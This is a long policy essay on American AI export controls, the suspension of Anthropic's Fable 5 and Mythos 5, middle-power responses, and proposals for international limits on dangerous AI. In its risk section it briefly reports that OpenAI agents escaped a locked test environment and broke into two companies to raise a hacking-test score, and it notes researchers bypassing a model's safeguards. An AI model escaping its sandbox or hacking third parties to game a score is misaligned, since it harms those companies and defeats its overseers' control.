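Because the order applied by nationality and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, the company cut off all users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Americans. Its older models remained available throughout. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after a 19-day suspension. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access for its foreign partners (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

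The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order removed very little danger, because attackers could have used other models.

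Foreign politicians responded within days. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but it would be wrong to "just accept this" and fail to diversify (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national security (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). The debate about dependence also revived in India (Whitford, Patel and Newman, *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down*, 2026).

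It is less clear that the order changed what governments did. The European Commission presented its plan for technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the order. The Commission aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years and envisages €422 billion of investment over a decade, but it has not confirmed where the money will come from.

The AI policy writer Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that Washington was thinking about domestic cybersecurity and did not seriously consider its allies. On this account, the administration was not blackmailing them, but that does not help a hospital in Toronto, because an ally cannot negotiate its way out of a decision it had no part in.

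The episode makes it harder to argue for common limits. A state that agrees not to train its own frontier model will have to use someone else's, and the June restriction showed how quickly a foreign government can take away that access. The restriction was also justified on safety grounds. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, complained in its note *Dependence Day?* (2026) that talk of "existential risk" serves to justify locking down the most advanced models. Governments that share this suspicion will want guaranteed access to frontier models before they agree to limit their own development.

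### Building together

One proposal is for middle powers to jointly build AI models that none of them can afford alone. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* made this case before the New Delhi summit. The United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, and the rest of the world released 13. A middle power can depend on one of the two leaders and risk coercion, or build its own models at a cost that is probably prohibitive. The paper therefore proposes that the EU start a club with countries such as Canada, India, Japan and South Korea to share the costs and invest partly in new methods, for instance in robotics. After the June order, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, called for a similar consortium to pool computing power.

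The obstacle is scale. If every country except the United States and China pooled its computing power, the total would be about 13 per cent of the American total by Epoch AI's 2025 count of known clusters, or 25 per cent by its estimate of the chips supplied since 2022. American companies also run some of the data centres in these countries. Leicht thinks middle powers are not set up to compete at the frontier. He still prefers deals that secure access to American models, but he grants that a real effort to compete there becomes the only reasonable course if the best models bring decisive economic and military power and Washington cannot be trusted to supply them. He sees growing evidence for both conditions.

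Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that the race is worthwhile. She told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller and more efficient models, and asked whether closing a gap of a few percentage points justified the cost. Her argument is strong for hospitals and schools but weaker for cyber defence, where an attacker's slightly better model may find the one flaw that the defender's model missed.

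### Pressing for limits together

Other middle powers want to restrain the leaders. By October 2026, 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, had issued a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). The signatories include Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Most such states have no frontier developer to protect, so a limit would affect them little now. That also gives other governments less reason to suspect their motives than if the United States or China had proposed the limit. Some middle powers also have leverage, since a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need.

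But 20 countries cannot bind the two that matter most, and Chatham House itself describes the statement as only a call to action. Britain did not sign, though its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised the General Assembly that his country would lead on a global agreement.

Several of the signatories are also tied to Washington's project. In June, 35 countries signed an American-led declaration on AI opportunity. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, said its point was that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The article lists Norway and Finland among the members of the Pax Silica consortium. In November, Australia, Singapore and the Emirates joined the United States and six others in an agreement to protect AI supply chains, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners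 sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). As these outlets describe them, neither text forbids members from supporting limits, but a government that has just promised to secure the supply chain will find it hard to threaten to interrupt it.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wants like-minded countries to both build and govern AI. These aims can conflict, because a state that has spent billions on a shared frontier laboratory has more to lose from limits on AI development. Solomon's coalition would be more persuasive if it opened its own laboratory to outside inspection before demanding the same of American and Chinese companies.

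## The United States government's case against international oversight

The United States government appeals to sovereignty to argue that no international body may direct what Americans build. Chinese officials also appeal to sovereignty, but they use it to claim a right to develop AI that other governments must not obstruct.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025: "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, Washington's view was that countries should keep control of their own AI policies and that the UN was the wrong place to manage the technology. Kratsios again warned against "bureaucracies and centralised control" at a summit in New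 Delhi in February 2026 (SpaceDaily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). His government then endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration, which suggests that it objects more to international authority than to joint statements.

President Trump has added a claim to lasting leadership in AI, which, unlike self-government, only one state can have. He told the UN in September 2026 that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there, according to the Russian technology site CNews. In that month's General Assembly debate, he proposed the name "super intelligence" because "artificial" suggests something unreal (Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026)). Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account of the 2025 speech, had already taken Kratsios to mean that America would lead "in perpetuity".

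In Shenzhen in November, Trump said of global regulation that "we won't allow that to happen", Hürriyet Daily News reported. Taken literally, this means the United States would not only refuse to join but also stop other states from agreeing on limits for their own laboratories, even if those limits did not apply to American companies at home.

### Why national control might be safer

American officials have mostly asserted their position rather than argued for it, but there is a good case for it. International bodies are slow. The UN's Global Dialogue, which began in September 2025, is to meet once a year, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The computing power behind leading models has more than tripled each year, so a limit that governments agreed at one meeting could be out of date by the next. In June 2026, by contrast, the US government issued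 its order against Anthropic's newest model three days after the release. A treaty body is unlikely to act that fast, although Washington did not consult the foreign users it cut off.

Another argument against oversight is that rivals would cheat. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China" (WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026)). He was talking about domestic law, but the argument is stronger against a treaty. If the United States kept to a limit and China secretly broke it, the United States would lose its lead and be no safer. Trump went further in an interview with CBS in November, saying that "China has no guardrails" (Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*). In fact, China has a safety framework for AI, but it only makes recommendations, and foreign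 governments have no right to check whether Chinese laboratories follow them. The argument about cheating would be much weaker if inspectors could reliably detect violations.

A third consideration is that some country will be ahead in any case, and one with elections, courts and a free press is more likely to correct its mistakes. Events in 2026 modestly support this. American voters were worried about jobs and data centres, the Democrats won the midterm elections in November, and within days Trump said he was ready to work with them on safeguards. But only Americans can vote in those elections, so if an American company's AI agents broke into a bank in Lagos, the bank's customers could not vote out the officials who failed to prevent it.

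A lead in AI also makes people safer only if the leader uses the extra time to be careful. Trump has treated the lead mainly as something to win, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown that month, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told them to "go ahead" and to stop pretending they needed permission. That leaves the companies to decide whether to use the lead for safety, and any company that slows down could fall behind its competitors.

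The last part of the case is that international oversight could lead to censorship. A world body for AI would include governments that punish criticism. If the body could decide which outputs were safe, those governments might press it to count political dissent as harmful, and a company that wanted one certificate for every market would have to apply the strictest definition of harm everywhere. This is a serious objection to global rules on model outputs. It has little force against a cap on training compute or a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, because neither depends on the opinions expressed in a model's outputs.

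### How the export controls work

The United States government refuses foreign control of American AI, but it has considerable control over AI in other countries because it decides who may buy the chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad rules against China's purchases of advanced chips on 7 October 2022, citing China's military modernisation. A year later it extended the rules to weaker chips and more chipmaking machinery, and effectively extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop China from buying through intermediaries (Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*).

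A seller first checks whether the chip, or a server that contains it, is powerful enough to be on the control list, then checks the destination and the buyer. By May 2025 a seller needed a licence to ship listed chips to China, to most of the Middle East, and to any company anywhere with its headquarters or parent company in China, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. In January 2025 the Biden administration had written the much wider AI Diffusion Rule, which included a worldwide licence requirement and quotas for many countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

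These rules left a gap, because Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently still rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers (National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)). BIS issued a rule to close the gap on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later.

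Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company from China or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this figure for a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s.

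The supplier also has to ask who the data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). For Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries, BIS now requires a licence for the shipment itself. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt but must report every month (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). The rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule.

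The government made an exception for Nvidia's H200, a chip about as fast as the H100 but with more memory. Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January BIS began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sent to American customers, independent testers in the United States had to examine the chips, and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country. Nvidia also asked to sell its faster Blackwell chips to China, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

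| Transaction | American rule in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia sells H200s to a company in China | Licence, case by case, with a cap and a tariff |
| Nvidia sells Blackwell chips to a company in China | Licence needed, and the administration has not approved such sales |
| A Malaysian company buys listed chips for local customers | Licence needed |
| An American company's data centre in Malaysia does the same | No licence, but monthly reports |
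| A German data centre buys chips to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Licence needed |
| The same data centre rents out 500 | Below the threshold |

Beijing then became an obstacle to the H200 sales. By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but they held back after guidance from Beijing, which wanted to support domestic chipmakers and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200s and related products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. About 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter mainland China. On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping such chips to China, but gave no reason.

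### Selling American AI to allies

Washington also promotes AI exports. Under an order by Trump, the Commerce Department approves groups of companies that offer a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and advertises the packages to foreign governments and businesses. William Kimmitt, the official in charge, said American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies around the world" (US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026)). The department had received 78 applications by July and named the first 33 groups on 16 November, the same day as the new chip rule, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*.

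Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* describes the programme's terms. At least 51 per cent of the hardware, by value, should normally come from the United States. Foreign companies may take part unless they are in China or have Chinese owners. The Commerce Department looks most favourably on proposals for markets where American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. Approved groups can get faster review of their export licences, help with federal financing and introductions to foreign officials.

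This is a real offer for a government with little computing power, but it also gives Washington leverage. An Indonesian ministry now needs an American licence to buy chips alone, and may get one sooner if it takes a whole approved package. It would then rely on American companies for its models and security as well.

In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft, not simply to approve deals that companies would make anyway. If most packages are such deals, the programme will do little for countries that could not already afford American AI.

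### The charge of hegemony

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September 2026 that opposition to global governance would help some major powers keep their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony, CNews reported. He was evidently accusing the United States of claiming full control over its own AI while restricting everyone else's.

For ordinary export controls, Washington can answer that it has a sovereign right to decide what leaves its territory, and that refusing to sell does not amount to giving the buyer orders. American officials also say that the controls protect national security. In a press release quoted by National Law Review, BIS described the November rule as a way to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements".

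This answer works less well for rented chips. Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese customer. The chips, the building and the company are all in Malaysia, yet the company needs the US government's permission. BIS is directing how computing power is used in another country, which Kratsios refused to let international bodies do in the United States.

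The US government can argue that the buyer accepted its conditions when it bought American chips, but those conditions were unclear at the time of the sale. BIS now says the ban on renting to Chinese companies dates from 2023, although it had earlier advised that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

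The details of the rules also weaken the claim that they are only about security. If the H200 would help the Chinese army, a 25 per cent tariff does not change that. Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, defended the sales partly on commercial grounds, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". At 40 per cent of their peak speed, the 750 H100s at the threshold would take more than ten years to reach the hypothetical treaty limit of 10²⁶ operations. A rule that applies to so little computing power is designed to hold back a rival's whole industry. That can be a legitimate aim between military competitors, but it makes it harder for Washington to complain when others describe its policy as a defence of American dominance.

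### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

The controls have probably contributed to China's small share of the world's AI computing power. Chinese companies went to considerable trouble to rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, which they would have had little reason to do if they could buy chips freely.

These workarounds made up for much of the loss. More than a third of China's computing power came by these two routes, based on Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling and the Institute for Progress's figures for the rest. This assumes that the institute's total includes the smuggled chips.

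It is much less clear that the controls slowed Chinese models. A critic can say that four years of restrictions have produced a lead of only 6.5 months, by the institute's estimate, while a supporter can say that China would be level or ahead without them. The estimate is consistent with both views, and nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without the controls. Chip restrictions also do not directly stop developers from training on the outputs of American models.

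The controls may also have encouraged Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies intensified work on their own AI chips after 2022, and that officials in Washington came to think H200 sales could slow China's push for independence. Beijing cast doubt on that plan in 2026 by keeping out the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, so part of China's shortage that year was its own choice. Those chips have nearly as much computing power as Epoch's middle estimate for all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

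The rental rule offers a better test. The 90-day period for existing arrangements ends in mid-February 2027. If BIS refuses most licences, Chinese developers could lose access to up to a million H100-equivalents in other countries, about a fifth of the institute's total. If the lag then grows well beyond 6.5 months during 2027 and nothing else important changes, the case for the controls will be much stronger. If it stays the same, supporters will need to explain why losing so many chips made so little difference.

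### The White House accord and Trump's "guardrails"

The administration moved a little towards domestic oversight in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to set up internal safety controls, have an internal team oversee them, bring in independent auditors or evaluators, and report to an independent committee of its board (Mint's *Trump tells AI giants to ‘self-police’*). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

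The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that no court can enforce it, though its text allows the promises to be made law later. A day earlier, OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model that did not meet safety standards in its own tests. Voluntary restraint can therefore work, but in this case it depended on the company choosing to act on the result. Trump described the government's role as punishing misconduct after it happens, telling Time magazine: "If they do bad things, I have a DOJ, I have an FBI" (Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026)). The threat of prosecution can deter reckless conduct, but prosecuting a company after a catastrophe would not reverse the harm.

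In the CBS interview in November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that regulation did not leave the United States second to China. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* notes that he did not say what kind he would accept. Less than two weeks later he rejected global regulation in Shenzhen, so his new openness to guardrails concerned American rules for American companies. He is more flexible when he deals with Xi directly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two agreed in China that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, though no written statement from the talks recorded the agreement (VOA).

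If Congress made the accord's audits compulsory, foreign governments would still have no say over American laboratories. But the United States would have auditors with legal access to its most advanced models, and a future president who wanted an agreement with other countries could offer to share the auditors' findings.

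## The case for common limits on the most dangerous AI

If Washington shared its auditors' findings, other governments would learn about a danger in an American laboratory but could do nothing to stop it. Advocates of common limits want states to agree in advance which AI nobody may build and which may be built only on certain conditions. Most are researchers, campaigners or employees of AI companies. They disagree about how strict the limits should be, but they all argue that states will take too much risk if each decides separately.

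### The argument from shared risk

The argument has four steps:

1. Some failures of very capable AI would do serious harm in every state, including states that had no part in developing it.
2. A state that develops such AI gets most of the benefit but bears only part of the possible harm.
3. A state that decides alone will therefore go ahead whenever its gain exceeds its own share of the expected harm.
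4. If many states do this, they create more risk between them than they would have accepted in a joint decision.

The argument for common limits on dangerous AI is mostly the same as the argument for limits on pollution. A factory owner who bears a tenth of the damage from his smoke will make more smoke than the town would choose. For AI, the argument depends on harm crossing borders, because states would have little reason for a common limit if each country's AI could harm only that country.

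AI companies are in a similar position, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer to slow down together, but none wants to do so alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a model treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, gives Elon Musk as an example. He has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, but has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him.

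### An example with five states

Suppose, to illustrate the argument with invented numbers, that five states can each build a powerful AI system, and that building one is worth 10 to the state that does it. Each system adds a 2 per cent chance of a disaster in which all five states would lose 200 each. Every state's expected loss from each system is therefore 2 per cent of 200, or 4.

A government that thinks only of its own country compares a gain of 10 with a loss of 4 and builds the system. It gets the same answer whatever the other four do. But its system also costs each of them 4, so the five states together lose 20 for a gain of 10. If all five build, each gains 10 and bears a loss of 4 from each of the five systems, which leaves it at 10 − 20 = −10. If none had built, each would be at 0. (Adding five chances of 2 per cent to get 10 is a small simplification. If the disasters were independent,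 the chance of at least one would be 9.6 per cent.)

If only two of the states can build, because of a treaty or because the others have no chips, each of the two ends up at 10 − 8 = +2 and each of the other three at −8. The three bear the full risk of both systems and get no benefit, but they are still slightly better off than when all five built, which left each state at −10. A limit can therefore benefit every state and still be very unfair. Such a limit also gives the two developers a reason to oppose any stricter rule, because a complete ban would take them from +2 to 0.

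The other three would break even if each received benefits worth 8. The developers could not provide this out of their own gains, because it would take 24 and they gained only 20 between them. They could provide it by sharing the system itself, for instance by letting hospitals in the other three states use it, if sharing took little away from their own gains. Then the developers would stay at +2 and the others would rise to 0, as long as nobody cut off the others' access.

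The result also depends heavily on the size of the risk:

| Chance of disaster that each system adds | What a state does alone | If all five build | If only two build | If none build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Builds | +5 each | +8 for the two, −2 for the others | 0 |
| 2% | Builds | −10 each | +2 for the two, −8 for the others | 0 |
| 6% | Does not build | −50 each | −14 for the two, −24 for the others | 0 |

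With these numbers, a ban makes all five states better off only if each system adds a risk of more than 1 per cent. Below that, they are better off if they all build. Above 5 per cent, a developer's own expected loss is larger than its gain, so a well-informed government would stop without a treaty. The case for a treaty is therefore strongest between 1 and 5 per cent, where the risk is serious but still worth taking for an individual state. This range widens with more developers, and if twenty states could build, its lower end would fall to 0.25 per cent.

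Rivalry also widens the range by raising the level of risk a state will accept. If a state that does not build also loses 5 because a rival pulls ahead, it will keep building until the risk from its own system passes 7.5 per cent. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else reached the same point. They therefore want a limit to cover every country.

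### What the proposals would require of states

The least demanding proposal came from employees of the leading AI companies, who published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. According to Willison (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated development means that AI systems do much of the research that produces the next AI systems. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the day after the letter was published and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures.

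Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow AI development if it ever became necessary. A government could agree to this without restricting any laboratory. It would have to fund research on ways to check compliance and start talking to other governments, which is probably why so many people with a stake in fast progress could sign.

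Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly and set out three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law now makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic and authoritarian governments would coordinate, "to the extent this is possible".

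The third step would begin with narrow agreements. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and mandatory testing of powerful models before release. States might later agree on a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Chinese laboratories would have to submit their models for testing while American export controls stayed in place. Amodei also wants tougher action against chip smuggling and against Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. He does not think American companies should slow down if Chinese ones are free to continue.

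The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, organised by two NGOs and launched at the UN in September 2025, covers more kinds of AI. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that no AI may do and no person may use AI for. It does not commit to a particular list, but its examples include letting AI launch nuclear weapons, releasing without control AI that can attack critical infrastructure, and building AI that can copy itself without human authorisation.

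Some of these examples would restrict a state much more than others. The one on weapons of mass destruction forbids only deploying an AI system that helps develop them, so a government could still build the system and keep it in a laboratory. The one on systems that people cannot switch off forbids developing them as well. Each party would have to write the red lines into national law, license advanced AI, require safety audits and punish violations. An independent international body would check compliance.

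The organisers hoped that by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of ministers would start them. The joint statement led by Norway and Finland falls short of the second outcome.

MIRI's model treaty is much stricter than the other three proposals. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which here means AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

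These thresholds are very low. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could train it again under these limits. They would also restrict poorer states much sooner than a limit of 10²⁶ would. A national cluster of 1,000 H100s would take years to reach 10²⁶ operations, but only 29 days to reach 10²⁴ and about seven hours to reach the threshold for monitoring. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, finds that they generally recommend lower thresholds than existing legislation, as MIRI does.

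Each party would also have to find and register the AI chips on its territory, while the coalition tracked new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many universities and ordinary companies. At the speed used above, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

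Parties would also have to ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because better methods make a limit on computing power less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years, a job that now takes 16 H100s would take less than one, and inspectors would have to look for single chips. The coalition would check compliance with the research ban partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Self-driving cars and other specialised uses would remain legal.

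States that refused to join the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If such a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, coalition members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Scher and colleagues compare this with past interventions to stop the spread of weapons. Other states would be imposing the treaty on governments that never signed it. States that joined would get security benefits and access to computing power for permitted uses.

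In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes a less drastic version. States would create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They would agree on limits with the agency, and each state would make those limits law. The agency could lower the limits as methods improved. Non-members would lose access to advanced chips, as in MIRI's treaty, and members would get technical help with managing their AI. Both plans depend on very few countries being able to make the chips.

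Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for their treaty and suggest building up to it in stages. The public is more favourable to slowing down AI than most governments are. In 2025, the AI Safety Newsletter reported that a letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence had more than 50,000 signatures. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Accepting foreign inspectors in American data centres would be a much bigger step.

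### Support from Chinese and Western scientists

Scientists from China and the West have jointly made the argument from shared risk several times, which makes it harder for Chinese officials to dismiss it as an American tactic. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between these scientists, issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which supports enforcing red lines through national regulation and international cooperation. According to the organisers of the Global Call, one of these red lines concerns AI that can copy or improve itself without human oversight.

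The Global Call has a similar range of signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed it. So did Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi, who heads an institute for AI safety in Beijing. Signatory organisations include the Chinese AI developer Z.ai. None of these signatories can commit a government, but Z.ai would find it harder to oppose red lines later, having publicly accepted the idea.

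Zeng also led a study with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. The study, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), argues that single countries struggle to constrain AI risks that cross borders, "yet no nation can remain unaffected". This is close to the first step of the argument. But people who agree on the danger can still disagree about who should manage it. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and their contributors, several of whom work for Chinese technology companies, recommend a system centred on the UN and criticise export controls for reducing the room for cooperation.

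### How large is the risk?

The 2 per cent in the example is invented, and no measured figure exists. Scher and colleagues rely on expert opinion instead. In a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent that year. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent.

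Scher and colleagues want a halt and chose numbers that support one. An opponent could point out that most people in the same survey put the chance below 10 per cent. All these estimates are opinions about systems that nobody has built, and there is no record of past disasters to check them against.

Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe also do not measure how much risk one more developer adds, and the case for a treaty depends on that. An expert who expects a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe might believe that the first laboratory to build superintelligence causes nearly all of it. A rule that cut the number of developers from five to two would then reduce the risk very little. Another expert with the same estimate might attribute the risk to competition, because companies that fear falling behind spend less time on testing. In that case even a modest slowdown could greatly reduce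 the risk.

Evidence from actual incidents is better but more limited. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score in a test of their hacking skills. Amodei worries that by some time between March and September 2027 such a group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That prediction is useful because people will be able to check it. But states could recover from the kind of damage he describes, so the prediction is a stronger argument for his narrow agreements than for a halt of several decades.

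The study by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a count of AI incidents that rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. More than 60 per cent of these incidents concerned matters such as digital security, privacy and transparency. The count shows that AI is causing more trouble as more people use it, but it provides almost no evidence about the risk of extinction.

By November, Amodei was objecting to the idea of a fixed probability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that the standards Anthropic wants others to match are "woefully inadequate". Much of the disagreement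 is about whether careful engineering can control a system smarter than its engineers, which nobody can yet test directly.

MIRI responds to this uncertainty by arguing that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, since governments take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out the downsides of a long halt. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, many people would die during a halt of diseases that AI could have cured. His estimate is as unproven as the estimates of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up valuable uses of AI, but they think the danger is worse.

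States could also reduce the damage a disaster would do, rather than its probability. In the example, halving the loss from 200 to 100 would bring all five developers from −10 to 0. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would be enough, because some attacks, perhaps those using biological weapons, may be much cheaper to carry out than to stop.

One way to get around the disagreement is to agree on a trigger. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not sure that slowing down would do more good than harm. They suggest that governments define in advance the point at which automated AI research becomes seriously dangerous, and give any company that passes it incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. A government that thinks the danger is remote could accept this rule because it would expect never to need it. Scher and colleagues object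 that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that a limit has to take effect before anyone trains the model. Neither side has a method for setting the trigger early enough without also stopping harmless work.

### Would limits preserve today's hierarchy?

A limit can protect the lead of whoever is ahead when it takes effect, unless it also makes the leaders retire or share their largest models. MIRI's proposed treaty would be especially hard on newcomers, because everyone could keep using existing models but nobody could train a new one above 10²⁴ operations. Its ban on research would also stop a new laboratory from catching up through better methods.

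The best reply is that the gap in computing power is growing, so most countries would fall further behind without a limit. A halt would stop the leaders as well, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead among its drawbacks. This reply works better for Kenya, which has no prospect of reaching the frontier soon, than for China, which is only about half a year behind and might catch up if development continued.

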